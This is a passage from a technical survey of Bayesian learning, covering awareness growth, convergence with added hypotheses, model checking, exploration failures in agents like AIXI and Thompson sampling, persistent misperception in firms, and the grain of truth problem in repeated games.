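Treating awareness growth as refinement does not settle how much of the catch-all's probability should go to short stories. De Canson separates the question of how to describe awareness growth from the question of which rules, if any, govern it.

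### Fewer rules than for evidence

Pettigrew takes six arguments for conditioning, some based on practical pay-offs and some on accuracy, and applies them to awareness growth. All six support the same rule when an agent learns evidence, but they lead to different conclusions when its awareness grows. Some place no constraint on the new probabilities, some place a modest one, and others constrain them so tightly that Pettigrew finds the result implausible.

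He argues that even the strict versions apply only while the agent still endorses its prior. Suppose you classify people's politics as liberal, centrist or conservative, and you give each option a probability of one third for your friend Jan, whose politics you know nothing about. You then learn that there are two kinds of liberal, classical liberals and ordoliberals. You might reasonably decide that you would have started with a quarter for each of the four positions if you had known this. Your probability that Jan is a liberal then rises from one third to one half, twice your probability that Jan is a conservative, although you have learned nothing about Jan.

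One could object that the number of names for liberals doesn't affect how many liberals there are. Pettigrew replies that political categories have no fixed levels, so it isn't obvious that the original three were the right units. The example will mostly persuade people who like to spread probability evenly, but he needs only the weaker claim that this response is not irrational.

Sometimes the agent clearly has to change its probabilities, but nothing determines how. Suppose you give probability one third each to Jan being a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, and then discover that Jan might instead be a leftist. If you kept your probabilities, you would pay £1 for each of three bets, one on each original option, that return £3 if they win. Together, these bets break even if Jan is a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, and lose £3 if Jan is a leftist, so you could lose money but never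 make any. You can avoid this by giving "leftist" some probability, but any positive amount will do.

An agent can decide in advance how to respond to each thing it might observe, but it can't plan for a particular new hypothesis without already having thought of it. New hypotheses are therefore more likely than new evidence to make people reconsider their starting point. Usually, though, a new hypothesis affects only related beliefs. For example, learning about a new political position gives you no reason to revise your estimate of how many white rhinos are left.

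### Convergence when hypotheses keep arriving

An open-minded agent may add hypotheses as it goes. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that its forecasts will still converge to the truth once the true world joins its class, if the number of additions is finite. This is because, after the last addition, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian with the true world in its class.

If an agent never stops adding hypotheses, its predictions may never converge to the true probabilities. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and the agent already has the correct hypothesis. Every so often, it adds a hypothesis that gives tails a probability of 1 on the next toss, and it assigns this new hypothesis a probability of 0.3. Each time, the agent's probability of tails is at least 0.3 when it should be 0.1. The next heads rules out the new hypothesis, but the agent soon adds another like it.

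An obvious remedy is to set aside a fixed amount of prior probability as a catch-all and take the priors of all new hypotheses from it. Earman worried that this would leave later theories with too little probability to compete. Sterkenburg and de Heide find a greater danger that they get too much, because someone who has already seen the data can invent a hypothesis that fits them perfectly. If a coin is fair, the true hypothesis gives any particular record of 20 tosses a probability of about one in a million, while a hypothesis tailored to that record gives it a probability of 1. Even if the tailored hypothesis starts with a prior a thousand times smaller, it ends up about a thousand times more probable than the true one, and the agent adopts its forecast for the next toss, however bad. Halving its prior only means that it needs one more toss to catch up.

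The solution is to treat each new hypothesis as if it had predicted the earlier data exactly as well as the agent did. This idea comes from the theory of combining expert forecasts. A new hypothesis then starts with a probability equal to its prior, so the ration works as intended. Once the true hypothesis has been added, the agent's forecasts of the next observation converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. Whether its forecasts of the whole future also converge is an open question.

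Open-minded Bayesianism had let old evidence support a new hypothesis, and this solution gives that up. The five positive tests would no longer support the hypothesis that the strips were contaminated, and Mercury's orbit would not support general relativity. The inspector could easily get new evidence by dipping a strip in boiled water, but physicists had to wait until the solar eclipse of 1919, when astronomers measured how much the sun bends starlight.

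The rule seems too harsh on Einstein, whose theory had no adjustable number he could tune to fit Mercury's orbit. An agent could instead penalise tailoring through the prior. There are about a million possible records of 20 tosses, and so a million equally tailored hypotheses. That is a reason to give each one a prior of at most one in a million, which would cancel the advantage of fitting the record perfectly. But open-minded Bayesianism doesn't require an agent to choose its priors this way.

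### Checking a model without a rival

Sterkenburg and de Heide assume that new hypotheses come from outside, and leave open when an agent should accept one. Working statisticians decide when to look for a new hypothesis by checking whether their model fits. Gelman and Shalizi (2011), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, argue that this checking and the revision that follows are crucial to successful Bayesian statistics but are not Bayesian updating.

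Their main example comes from Gelman's research on American voters. The team began with a model in which richer people were more likely to vote Republican. States could differ in how Republican they were overall, but income had the same effect in every state. When they plotted the model's curves against the survey averages, the curves didn't fit. They then let the effect of income vary by state and found that the gap between rich and poor voters was much larger in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election, they wanted estimates for separate ethnic groups. The improved model failed too, so they expanded it again. They used Bayesian updating to fit the models but never calculated the probability that any of them was true.

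Gelman and Shalizi point out that Bayesian software works as if one of its candidate models were exactly right, while the statistician is sure that none of them is and so has to watch for errors the software can't detect. They argue that adding a catch-all hypothesis to cover every other possibility would not fix this, because it would generally have a large effect on the posterior even if someone could work out its likelihood.

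One common way to look for errors is a *posterior predictive check*:

1. Draw a candidate at random from the posterior.
2. Use it to simulate a data set of the same size as the real one.
3. Repeat many times, and see whether the real data look unusual among the simulated ones.

An agent starts out treating every fixed bias as equally likely, then sees ten tosses of the strictly alternating coin. The real record switches between heads and tails nine times. The simulated records switch about four times on average, and only about one in 700 switches nine times, so something is wrong with the assumption of a fixed bias.

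The result depends on what the statistician counts. If she had counted heads, she would have noticed nothing wrong, because 59% of the simulated records have at least five heads, as the real one does. The model's estimate of the bias comes from the number of heads, so the model will nearly always match the real record on that count. Statisticians disagree about how many faults these checks miss.

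With enough data, any model in social science will fail some check, and Gelman and Shalizi say the aim of checking is to learn how a model fails and whether the failure matters for the question at hand. They value checking mainly because it can be done without a rival model. For example, by the early twentieth century, physicists could tell from Mercury's orbit and several other anomalies that Newtonian physics had serious problems, although they had nothing to replace it with.

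### Is checking a kind of updating?

A Bayesian can reply that checking a model is informal updating over a larger class of models. On this view, a statistician who counts switches between heads and tails must already suspect that each toss depends on the last, so she is comparing her model with an alternative, even if she hasn't written it down. Gelman and Shalizi acknowledge this reading but reject it.

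The coin example supports this. Suppose the agent had also considered a coin that always alternates and is equally likely to start with heads or tails, and given it a prior of one in a thousand. The record has a probability of 1/2 under this hypothesis and 1/2,772 under the original class, averaged over every bias. The alternating coin's probability therefore rises to 0.58. Updating finds the same fault as the check, but also identifies the likely explanation and gives its probability.

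The reply also explains why switches were worth counting. A fair coin gives every specific sequence of ten tosses the same probability, 1/1,024. Nobody would find heads, tails, tails, heads, heads, tails, heads, tails, tails, tails suspicious, but perfect alternation stands out because a simple alternative hypothesis would make it very likely.

But this works only once someone has described the alternative and given it a prior. The second voting model includes the first as the special case where income has the same effect in every state, so a statistician who had started with the second could have discovered the differences between states by updating alone. In 2008, though, updating would not have been enough. Starting with a still larger model would only postpone the problem, since Putnam's argument shows that no computable class includes every computable world.

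The physicists are a harder case for the reply. Around 1900 they had good reason to think that Newtonian physics was wrong in some way, but that suspicion doesn't give Mercury's orbit any particular probability. To describe their reasoning as updating, we would have to choose a likelihood for the catch-all, and the inspector's table shows how much would depend on our choice. Even when a suspicion is too vague for Bayes' rule, a statistician may be able to use it to decide what to plot.

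Checking also carries a risk, because someone who keeps revising a model until it passes every check is producing the tailored hypotheses that can stop an agent from converging. In the 2008 data, voters in New York's second-lowest income group seemed to support John McCain much more than the groups just above and below them did. Gelman and Shalizi found this suspicious and recommend looking at other surveys next, since they may have learned all they can from this one.

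## When the agent's own actions decide what it sees

Many learners only ever get the evidence that their own choices produce. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, give the examples of a firm that sets high prices and so observes demand only at high prices, and a platform that sees only how users respond to the content it recommends. Such a learner can have the true world in its model class, update perfectly and still never find out what it most needs to know.

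### Accurate forecasts and untried options

Leike proves that under realizability, meaning that the true world is in the class, the agent's estimate of the reward from continuing with its policy converges to the correct value, whatever that policy is. This follows from merging, which holds along the history that the policy produces. But if another policy would earn twice as much and the agent underestimates it, the agent has no reason to switch, so it gets no evidence of its mistake.

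Suppose an agent can go through one of two doors each day. The left door always pays 0.5. The right door either pays 1 every day or locks behind the agent and pays nothing ever again. The agent gives these two worlds probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, so going right is worth 0.4 a day on average and going left is worth 0.5. It goes left and receives 0.5, which it would receive in either world, so the probabilities stay at 0.4 and 0.6 and the agent goes left every day after that. If the right door actually pays 1 every day, the agent earns half of what it could have, even though it gave the true world a large prior probability and correctly predicted every payment it received.

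Making the agent more patient doesn't lead it to try the right door, because the ruin would last as long as the reward. If a bad right door lost the agent only one day's reward, the agent would try the door whenever it valued each day's reward more than a third as much as the previous day's.

It is hard to call this agent foolish, since it sees a 60% chance of permanent ruin, and if the door is a trap, no learner can discover that safely. Leike concludes that no policy can keep its losses small in every world, because some worlds contain mistakes that can't be undone. The priors that make AIXI follow an arbitrary policy are an extreme case of the same problem, in which every departure from the policy appears to risk permanent ruin, as opening the locked door does here.

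### Good enough

A more modest hope is that a Bayes-optimal agent will eventually do as well as any agent could from the position it has reached. Leike calls this *asymptotic optimality*. An agent that has fallen into a trap meets this standard, since nothing it does could improve its results. Laurent Orseau proved that Bayes-optimal agents can still fail to meet it if their model class contains every computable world.

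His proof uses a world in which the agent can collect 0.5 at every step or set out on an expedition that pays nothing. The later an expedition starts, the longer it lasts, until a single one takes up almost all of the future that the agent cares about. Suppose the agent kept setting out forever. Its forecasts of its own reward would become accurate, so eventually it would set out expecting to earn almost nothing. But everything the agent has observed is consistent with this world, so the world still has at least its prior weight w, and the agent could expect at least w × 0.5 by staying. A Bayes-optimal agent would not choose the worse option, so it must eventually stop exploring.

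A second world could be identical until the agent has stopped, after which an expedition would lead to a reward of 1 at every step. The agent never finds out and goes on collecting 0.5 forever. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

The argument depends on worlds that can change without any sign the agent would notice. Bayes-optimal agents do become optimal in some smaller classes, such as the class of worlds with finitely many states where the agent can always return to any state it has left. In these worlds, the agent becomes optimal if it looks further and further ahead as time passes, but it can get stuck if it always looks the same distance ahead.

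### Acting on a randomly drawn world

The modified AIXI mentioned earlier uses *Thompson sampling*, a method that William Thompson proposed in 1933. The agent draws a world at random from its posterior and acts as if that world were the true one. In Leike's version, the agent follows the best policy for the drawn world long enough to cover nearly all of the future reward that matters, then draws again from its updated posterior.

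Leike proves that this agent is asymptotically optimal if the candidate worlds can be numbered in a list and the true one has positive weight. The argument divides the worlds into three groups. In the first, the best policy is also nearly the best in the true world, so drawing one of them does no harm. Worlds in the second group predict more reward than the agent can get in the true world. When the agent acts on one of these, it gets less reward than predicted, which lowers that world's weight. The remaining worlds predict too little reward, and acting on them may teach the agent nothing. But the true world's weight doesn't shrink to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it or others like it, and then gets more reward than the worlds in the third group predicted.

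Staying with each draw matters because some discoveries require a long sequence of actions, which an agent that switched to a new draw at every step might never complete. The guarantee is that the expected shortfall tends to zero. A large shortfall therefore becomes unlikely at any given late time, but occasional ones may continue forever.

Thompson sampling is no safer than Bayes-optimal behaviour. In front of the two doors, each draw has a 40% chance of selecting the world with the good right door, and going left never changes that chance. The agent is therefore certain to go right eventually. If the right door is a trap, the agent is ruined, but it still counts as asymptotically optimal because every policy earns zero from then on. Asymptotic optimality is a more useful guarantee in worlds where the agent can recover from mistakes. Leike shows that in such worlds, under mild conditions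 on how the agent discounts the future, its total loss relative to the best policy grows more slowly than time, so its average loss per step goes to zero.

### A firm that never learns what advertising does

These failures involve ruin or sudden changes, but a learner can also fail in a stable and forgiving world. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026) prove this for one of the simplest models in statistics in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*.

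A firm chooses the size of an advertising campaign, x, and then observes its sales, y:

y = α + βx + noise

α is what the firm would sell without advertising, β is the return to advertising, and the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The firm knows all of this except the values of α and β. Its prior is a bell curve over both, which rules out no pair of values, so the model is correctly specified. A statistician given campaigns of many different sizes would soon learn both numbers, but the firm chooses each campaign based on its current beliefs.

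If the firm always ran campaigns of the same size, it would learn only the total, α + βx, because a higher α with a lower β would fit equally well. How much it can learn about β depends on the sum of the squared differences between each campaign's size and the average size. The firm's estimates converge to the true values if this sum grows without limit, but if the sum stays finite, the estimate of β settles on a wrong value with probability 1.

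Suppose α and β are both 10, a campaign of size x costs x²/2, and the firm maximises its expected profit in each period. The best size is then equal to the firm's estimate of β. A firm that believes α is 26 and β is 8 runs campaigns of size 8:

| Campaign size | Cost | Sales the firm predicts | True average sales | Profit the firm predicts | True average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 90 | 90 | 58 | 58 |
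| 10 | 50 | 106 | 110 | 56 | 60 |

The firm predicts sales of 90 and gets 90 on average, so nothing seems wrong. It could earn 60 with a larger campaign but expects to earn only 56 from it. A few campaigns of size 10 would expose the error, because sales would be about 4 higher than predicted. With a campaign of size 8.1, sales would differ from the prediction by only 0.2 on average, which is hard to detect when the noise has a standard deviation of 1.

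This belief lies on a curve of self-supporting beliefs. For any estimate b of the return to advertising, a baseline sales estimate of 10 + 10b − b² makes the firm's predictions correct at the campaign size it chooses.

### Why small adjustments are not enough

Noise in a real firm's sales keeps changing its beliefs, and therefore its campaigns, but Kaji and colleagues show that these adjustments die out too quickly for the firm to escape if the rule that turns beliefs into actions meets two conditions. Campaigns of just two different sizes, repeated often enough, would reveal both α and β.

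The first, smoothness, requires the firm's action to change smoothly with its beliefs when the firm is close to certain. The second, *transversality*, requires the action to respond to changes in belief that the current data cannot test because they leave the predicted outcome of the current action the same. Suppose the firm's estimates move from 26 and 8 to 25.2 and 8.1. It still predicts sales of 90 from a campaign of size 8, but it now prefers a campaign of size 8.1, so its rule meets the second condition.

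For any bell-curve prior and almost every true pair of α and β that meets both conditions, the firm's estimate of β converges to a wrong value with probability 1. "Almost every" means that any exceptions have zero area on a graph of α against β.

The proof follows the gap between the firm's next campaign and the average of its past ones. A small gap provides little information about β, so the estimate barely moves. The next campaign then barely changes, which keeps the gap small. In each period, the gap is multiplied by a random factor that averages about 1. Repeated multiplication by such factors tends to shrink a number. For example, if the factor is equally likely to be 1.5 or 0.5, its average is 1, but multiplying by one of each leaves 0.75 of the original number.

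As the firm learns more about β, the factor moves closer to 1 and the gaps shrink more slowly. The hard part of the proof is showing that they still shrink fast enough for their squares to have a finite sum. This can happen even if the firm never stops adjusting. For example, gaps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on never reach zero, but their squares add up to about 1.64.

A rule can do better even though it ignores untestable changes in belief. Suppose a decision maker always chooses the action that it expects to produce an outcome of exactly zero. A change in belief that leaves this prediction at zero doesn't change the action, so the rule violates transversality. Kaji and colleagues consider the case where the true values are α = 0 and β = 1. If the prior is concentrated near these values, the decision maker learns the truth with probability close to 1, because the gaps shrink slowly enough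 that the sum of their squares grows without limit.

The same failure affects a firm that does not try to maximise profit and instead spends a base amount plus a fixed multiple of the estimated return. In another example, a central bank adjusts a policy instrument to control inflation. It fails to learn the instrument's effect whether it acts cautiously because of its uncertainty or ignores that uncertainty.

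### How large are the errors?

"Wrong" in this theorem means "not exactly right". The firm's final posterior for β is a bell curve of positive width around its estimate, so the firm need not be overconfident about what it has learned. In the advertising example, the lost profit is half the square of the error in β, so an error of 2 costs 2 per period and an error of 0.1 costs 0.005. The theorem sets no minimum size for the error, so by itself it doesn't show that firms lose much.

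A separate result covers large errors by a firm that starts out confident and wrong. If the firm's prior is concentrated tightly enough around a self-supporting belief such as 26 and 8, the firm stays close to that belief forever with a probability that can be as close to 1 as one likes. This happens even though the prior doesn't rule out the truth and the firm revises both numbers by Bayes' rule.

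Firms that start with the same unbiased beliefs can still end up with different ones. Kaji and colleagues simulated 2,000 advertisers with the same prior, centred on the true values of 10 and 10, and let each run 5,000 campaigns. The firms differed only in the noise in their sales. By the end, their estimates lay very close to the curve of self-supporting beliefs and had almost stopped changing, with 56% of the firms overestimating their baseline sales and 44% underestimating them.

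A firm that knows its own decision rule can work this out in advance, so in the advertising example it should be certain from the start that it will never learn β exactly. This is the reverse of Belot's complaint that Bayesians have to be certain of success. The two results are compatible because Lévy's theorem applies only to questions one could answer from the complete sequence of observations, and the sequence that the firm's choices produce doesn't determine β exactly.

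### Firms that plan ahead

So far, the firm has considered only the current period's profit. An agent that plans ahead, like the one with the two slot machines, also values information. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, ask whether valuing information is enough to restore learning. Their agent maximises the discounted sum of all future payoffs. With a discount factor of 0.99, a given profit is worth 99% as much if it arrives one period later.

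The answer is no. For every discount factor below 1, a firm with an optimal plan ends up with a wrong estimate of β with probability 1. This result requires the best action for the true α and β to be unique and some similar conditions to hold. In the advertising example, these conditions fail only if β exactly equals the smallest or largest campaign size allowed.

This happens because experiments lose value as the firm becomes more certain. When its beliefs are concentrated, a small departure from the action that looks best costs the firm an amount proportional to the square of the departure, and the information gained is worth an amount of the same order. The firm may keep experimenting, but only on a tiny scale. The proof is harder than for the short-sighted firm because an optimal plan may jump between equally good actions, so it need not be smooth. Kaji and colleagues address this by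 showing that an optimal plan always stays very close to a smooth rule in the situations that matter.

Their simulations use a discount factor of 0.6, which makes the firms very impatient, so the simulations illustrate the theorem without testing its most surprising cases. With α and β both equal to 1, firms that started with an estimate of 0.5 for β had a median estimate of 0.53 after 1,000 periods, even though the true value was only one standard deviation from their starting estimate. Firms that started at 1.5 ended with a median of 1.36. From a third starting point, some firms stopped learning near a wrong estimate and others kept learning.

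Only an infinitely patient agent, which cares about its average reward over an endless future, can learn completely without sacrificing any of that average. It can keep experimenting even if the total lost reward keeps growing, provided that the total grows more slowly than time. Computer scientists usually judge methods such as Thompson sampling by this kind of long-run standard. An agent that discounts the future gives more weight to early losses, and the losses from exploration come early. Learning the truth and maximising discounted reward are therefore different goals, and in this model no agent can achieve both.

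The model is narrow, with a linear, stable world and a firm that learns only from its own campaigns. Kaji and colleagues acknowledge that outside data, compulsory experiments or competitors' actions could change the conclusion.

### When the class is wrong as well

Berk's theorem doesn't cover an agent whose actions affect the data, because the closest candidate and the agent's choice of action then depend on each other. In 2016 Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo defined a steady state of this loop, the *Berk–Nash equilibrium*. It is a pair consisting of an action and a belief, such that:

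- the action is the best one according to the belief;
- the belief gives weight only to candidates with the smallest KL divergence from the outcomes that the action really produces.

The firm that believes 26 and 8 and runs campaigns of size 8 is in such an equilibrium. Its forecasts are exactly right at that size, so its KL divergence is zero. A misspecified class may contain no candidate that fits this well at any action, but the definition still applies.

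Paul Heidhues, Botond Kőszegi and Philipp Strack used this idea in 2018 to study overconfidence. Their agent is certain of an inflated view of its own ability and tries to learn about another factor that affects its results. In the advertising example, the agent could be a manager who is certain that sales would be 26 without advertising, when the true figure is 10. Suppose the manager starts with the correct return to advertising, 10, and so chooses the best campaign size. The manager expects sales of 126 but gets only about 110. Because the manager is certain of the baseline, he or she concludes that advertising is less effective than it seemed. A return of 8.4 would explain the result.

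The manager cuts the campaign to 8.4, and sales come to about 94, still below the 96.6 that the new belief predicts. Explaining this shortfall takes a return of about 8.1, and the next result lowers the estimate to 8.02. The estimates approach 8, where the forecasts finally come true. Average profit has fallen from 60 to 58 along the way. The manager began with the best possible action, and each round of learning made it worse. (A manager who used all past campaigns at each step, as Bayes' rule requires, would take longer to reach the same point.)

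The manager ends up with the same belief that the open-minded firm could hold. Heidhues and his co-authors needed an agent that never questions its own ability to get this result, but Kaji and colleagues show that an agent willing to revise every belief can also remain at that belief if it starts close enough to it and confident enough.

### Beliefs that lock in and beliefs that never settle

Thompson sampling explores through its random draws, which might help it escape such equilibria, but Leike's guarantee requires the true world to be in the class. Dai and colleagues drop this requirement and study the simplest case, with two actions and two candidate models, both of which may be wrong.

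Their main illustration is a firm choosing between two prices while learning about demand. Suppose a low price really earns 5 on average and a high price earns 6. The firm has one model in which the low price is better and one in which the high price is better. Everything depends on where each model goes wrong:

| | Profit at low price | Profit at high price |
|---|---|---|
| True average | 5 | 6 |
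| Case 1: model favouring the low price | 5 | 4 |
| Case 1: model favouring the high price | 3 | 6 |
| Case 2: model favouring the low price | 7 | 6 |
| Case 2: model favouring the high price | 5 | 8 |

In case 1, each model is right about its favoured price and too pessimistic about the other. Charging either price produces evidence for the model that favours it, which makes the firm more likely to charge that price again. Dai and colleagues call this *self-confirming*. The firm eventually becomes certain of one model, and which one depends on early luck. If it starts with even odds, it has a 50% chance of ending up with the low price and losing 1 in nearly every period from then on. Drawing models at random doesn't prevent this, because the firm draws the other model less and less often as that model's weight falls.

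In case 2, each model overestimates what the firm would earn at its favoured price and is right about the other price. When the firm charges the low price, it earns 5, as the other model predicted, so it becomes more likely to switch. After it switches, it earns 6 instead of the predicted 8 and becomes less confident in that model too. This case is *self-defeating*. The posterior never converges, even with infinite data, and the firm keeps changing its prices although demand never changes. With these numbers, it charges the low price half of the time in the long run and earns 0.5 less per period on average than if it always charged the high price.

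In the remaining case, one model is closer to the truth at both prices, and the posterior converges to it from any starting odds. The firm may still choose the less profitable price. A model that predicts profits of 5.6 and 5.5 is closer to the truth than one that predicts 3 and 8, but only the second model ranks the two prices correctly.

Larger classes can also produce beliefs that never settle, but Dai and colleagues expect endless switching among all the candidates to become rarer as the class grows. The posterior is then more likely to settle on one model or keep moving among a few. Beliefs can also cycle endlessly without random draws. In 1991 Yaw Nyarko described a monopolist with a wrong model of demand whose beliefs cycle forever. Drew Fudenberg, Gleb Romanyuk and Strack found in 2017 that a patient agent with a misspecified prior may never settle in a case where a short-sighted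 one does. Giacomo Lanzani showed in 2025 that even an agent that suspects its model is wrong may go through cycles of behaviour.

### Which errors survive competition

*Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020, revised 2025) studies when people with wrong models lose out to people with better ones. In its setting, people meet in pairs and play a game. Each person has a model with some adjustable parts and fits it to the data from these encounters. A model spreads if the people who use it actually earn more, whatever they believe they earn.

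An error can benefit the person who makes it because it changes how other people respond. A business that overestimates demand may produce so much that a rational competitor cuts back. One of the most successful errors resembles an illusion of control, in which people think that the outcome depends only on their own actions. Against an opponent with a correct model, such people end up playing the strategy they would have committed to in advance if they could. They also adapt this strategy to the game they are in, because they continue to learn from their results. Someone with a single fixed false belief can't adapt, and He and Libgober identify conditions under which only errors that leave room for learning can displace the correct model.

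Whether a mistaken model benefits the people who hold it can also depend on how common it is. While the model is rare, they may earn less than people with a rival model against every type of opponent, but they may earn more on average once most people share their model. They then mostly meet one another, and the data from those encounters can lead them to more profitable beliefs.

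## When the world contains other learners

When two people each fit a model to the other's behaviour, each is part of the world the other is trying to learn, so realizability has to hold for both at once. If one of them adds a hypothesis about the other to their class, this can change the behaviour that the hypothesis describes, whereas adding the right bias to a class of models of a coin doesn't change the coin.

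Suppose Ann has a class of policies that Ben might be following, and Ben has a class for Ann. Each computes a policy that is Bayes-optimal given a mixture over their class. If Ann's class lacks Ben's policy, she can add it, but that changes her mixture, which may change her own Bayes-optimal policy to one that Ben's class lacks. If Ben then adds Ann's new policy, his own may change in turn, and so on. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, the players can escape this loop only if their classes already contain the Bayes-optimal policies of anyone who uses those classes. The *grain of truth problem* is to find reasonably large classes with this property.

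### Two players who each expect a coin

In matching pennies, two players simultaneously turn a penny to heads or tails. Ann wins if the pennies match, and Ben wins if they don't. Suppose each thinks the other is tossing a coin and considers every bias equally likely, so both forecast with Laplace's rule. Each then makes the move with the better chance of winning, choosing heads if the chances are equal.

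| Round | Ann's probability that Ben plays heads | Ann plays | Ben's probability that Ann plays heads | Ben plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | heads | 1/2 | heads |
| 2 | 2/3 | heads | 2/3 | tails |
| 3 | 1/2 | heads | 3/4 | tails |
| 4 | 2/5 | tails | 4/5 | tails |
| 5 | 1/3 | tails | 2/3 | tails |
| 6 | 2/7 | tails | 4/7 | tails |
| 7 | 1/4 | tails | 1/2 | heads |
| 8 | 1/3 | tails | 4/9 | heads |

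Neither player chooses moves at random. Ann's moves come in runs of 3, 7, 11 and so on, and Ben's in runs of 1, 5, 9 and so on. Each player's frequency of heads approaches one half, and so do their forecasts. Either player could win nearly every round by expecting the other to repeat the last move, but someone who only counted heads would conclude that both were tossing fair coins.

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, explain an argument by the economist John Nachbar using players whose model classes contain only coins. The best response to a coin of uncertain bias is almost always to play one side for certain, so the players make their beliefs false by acting on them. Nachbar argues that in games like this it is hard to find any plausible family of beliefs whose best responses belong to the family.

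### What a grain of truth guarantees

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only their own. In a single round of matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads with probability one half. The usual justification for expecting equilibrium is that each player correctly predicts the others and responds optimally, but this doesn't explain how players come to predict correctly.

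Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, used Bayesian updating to explain how players can reach equilibrium. Their players repeat a game forever, seeing every move and knowing their own payoffs but not necessarily anyone else's. If each player's prior gives some probability to the policies the others are actually following, and each plays a Bayes-optimal policy, their forecasts merge with the truth, so each eventually responds optimally to a nearly correct forecast. For any small ε, play eventually looks almost the same as in an *ε-Nash equilibrium*, where no player could gain more than ε by switching policies.

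The repeated prisoner's dilemma provides a class that meets the condition. In each round, both players get 2 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. For each round t, the class contains a policy that cooperates before round t and defects from then on. If the other player defects earlier, the policy defects forever after that. The class also contains the policy that cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever.

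Whatever prior a player has over this class, some best response to it is also in the class. Once anyone has defected, every policy in the class defects forever, so the player should too. The player therefore only has to choose when to defect first. For example, a reasonably patient player who is sure that the other will defect from round 10 should defect from round 9.

Suppose Ann mostly expects Ben to defect from round 10, and Ben mostly expects Ann to defect from round 20. Ann's best response is to defect from round 9, and Ben's is to wait until round 19. Ann's defection in round 9 surprises Ben, but his prior gave it some probability. From round 10 onwards both defect, as both now expect. They have reached a Nash equilibrium even though Ann never learns that Ben had planned to cooperate until round 19.

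Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that adding just one policy, tit-for-tat, breaks this arrangement. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Suppose Ann is 80% sure that Ben will defect from round 10 on, gives tit-for-tat nearly all of the remaining 20%, and values each round's payoff at 90% of the previous round's. Her best plan is to cooperate for nine rounds, defect in the tenth, and return to cooperating if Ben cooperated in the tenth. She learns from his move in that round which policy he is following, and if it is tit-for-tat, he will cooperate again one round after she does.

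No policy in the enlarged class does this. The dated policies never return to cooperation after the other player defects, and tit-for-tat would not defect in round 10 against someone who had always cooperated. Ann could add her plan to the class, but a player who thinks others may follow it could have yet another best response. Leike and colleagues consider this typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the worlds in its class.

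### Four properties that conflict

Nachbar proved that the difficulty is not limited to badly chosen examples. His result covers repeated games like matching pennies, in which no single move is always at least as good as the alternatives and a player would benefit from seeing the other's move first. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, summarise it as a conflict between four properties of a class of policies:

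- **Learnability:** each player learns to predict the other's moves.
- **Caution and symmetry:** if a policy is in the class, so are simple variations on it, such as the same policy with heads and tails swapped.
- **Purity:** for every policy in the class that involves chance, the class also contains a deterministic one that only makes moves to which the first gives a probability above some fixed ε.
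- **Consistency:** each player always has a nearly best response in the class.

In matching pennies, the conflict works roughly as follows. Suppose Ann's nearly best response is in the class. By purity, the class also contains a deterministic version of it. By caution and symmetry, the class contains a policy for Ben that always plays the opposite of that version's move. Against this policy, Ann's original policy has a chance above ε of losing every round. But by learnability, Ann would come to predict Ben's moves and could then win every round by matching them, so her original policy wasn't a nearly best response.

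### Payoffs that never balance

Nachbar's theorem is about classes of policies, while Foster and Young's applies to any method of learning from observed moves, Bayesian or not. They add a small random amount to each payoff in matching pennies. These amounts are drawn once, before the first round, and each player learns only their own. In one of their illustrations, the players compete for ice cream, milk shakes, coke and chips instead of money, so neither knows exactly how much the other cares about each outcome.

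Suppose first that the players care only about the current round. If Ann's forecast of Ben's choice favours tails, and so she plays tails for certain, then Ben, if he predicts her well, will play heads for certain. Ann's forecast will then be badly wrong. Both players can predict well only if at least one of them chooses at random and the other expects it.

But a perfectly rational player chooses at random only if both moves have exactly the same expected payoff. If Ben thinks after ten rounds that Ann will play heads with probability 0.127, his four payoffs must make his two moves equally good at exactly that probability. When payoffs are drawn from a continuous range, the chance of this is zero. Only finitely many histories are possible by any given round, so the players can hold only finitely many forecasts, and the chance that the payoffs make a player's moves equally good at any of them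 is still zero. So at least one player predicts badly in every round.

Patient players are harder to analyse because they might follow elaborate plans that involve no chance but are predictable. Foster and Young rule this out for matching pennies and similar games. In these games, one player's gain is nearly the other's loss, and each can guarantee an average close to zero by tossing a fair coin. If both predicted well for a long stretch, neither could expect much more than zero, so neither could be making a predictable move the other could exploit. Both would have to randomise for many consecutive rounds, which again requires payoffs that have zero probability.

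The theorem is that if the random amounts are small enough, then with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict the other and play never settles near a Nash equilibrium. Learning to predict here means only that the average squared error of a player's forecasts tends to zero, which allows occasional large errors.

### Reflective oracles

For 22 years after Kalai and Lehrer's paper, nobody found a large class with a grain of truth. The breakthrough came from a device that Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described in 2015. A *reflective oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. It works as follows:

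1. A question consists of a program, an input and a number p between 0 and 1. It asks whether the program, given that input, outputs 1 with a probability greater than p.
2. If the program does output 1 with a probability greater than p, the oracle must answer yes.
3. If the program outputs 0 with a probability greater than 1 − p, the oracle must answer no.
4. In all other cases, the oracle may answer yes, no or at random.

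If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever, the oracle must answer yes when p is below 0.3 and no when p is above 0.5. Between those values it can give either answer, which amounts to dividing the remaining 0.2 probability between the outputs 1 and 0.

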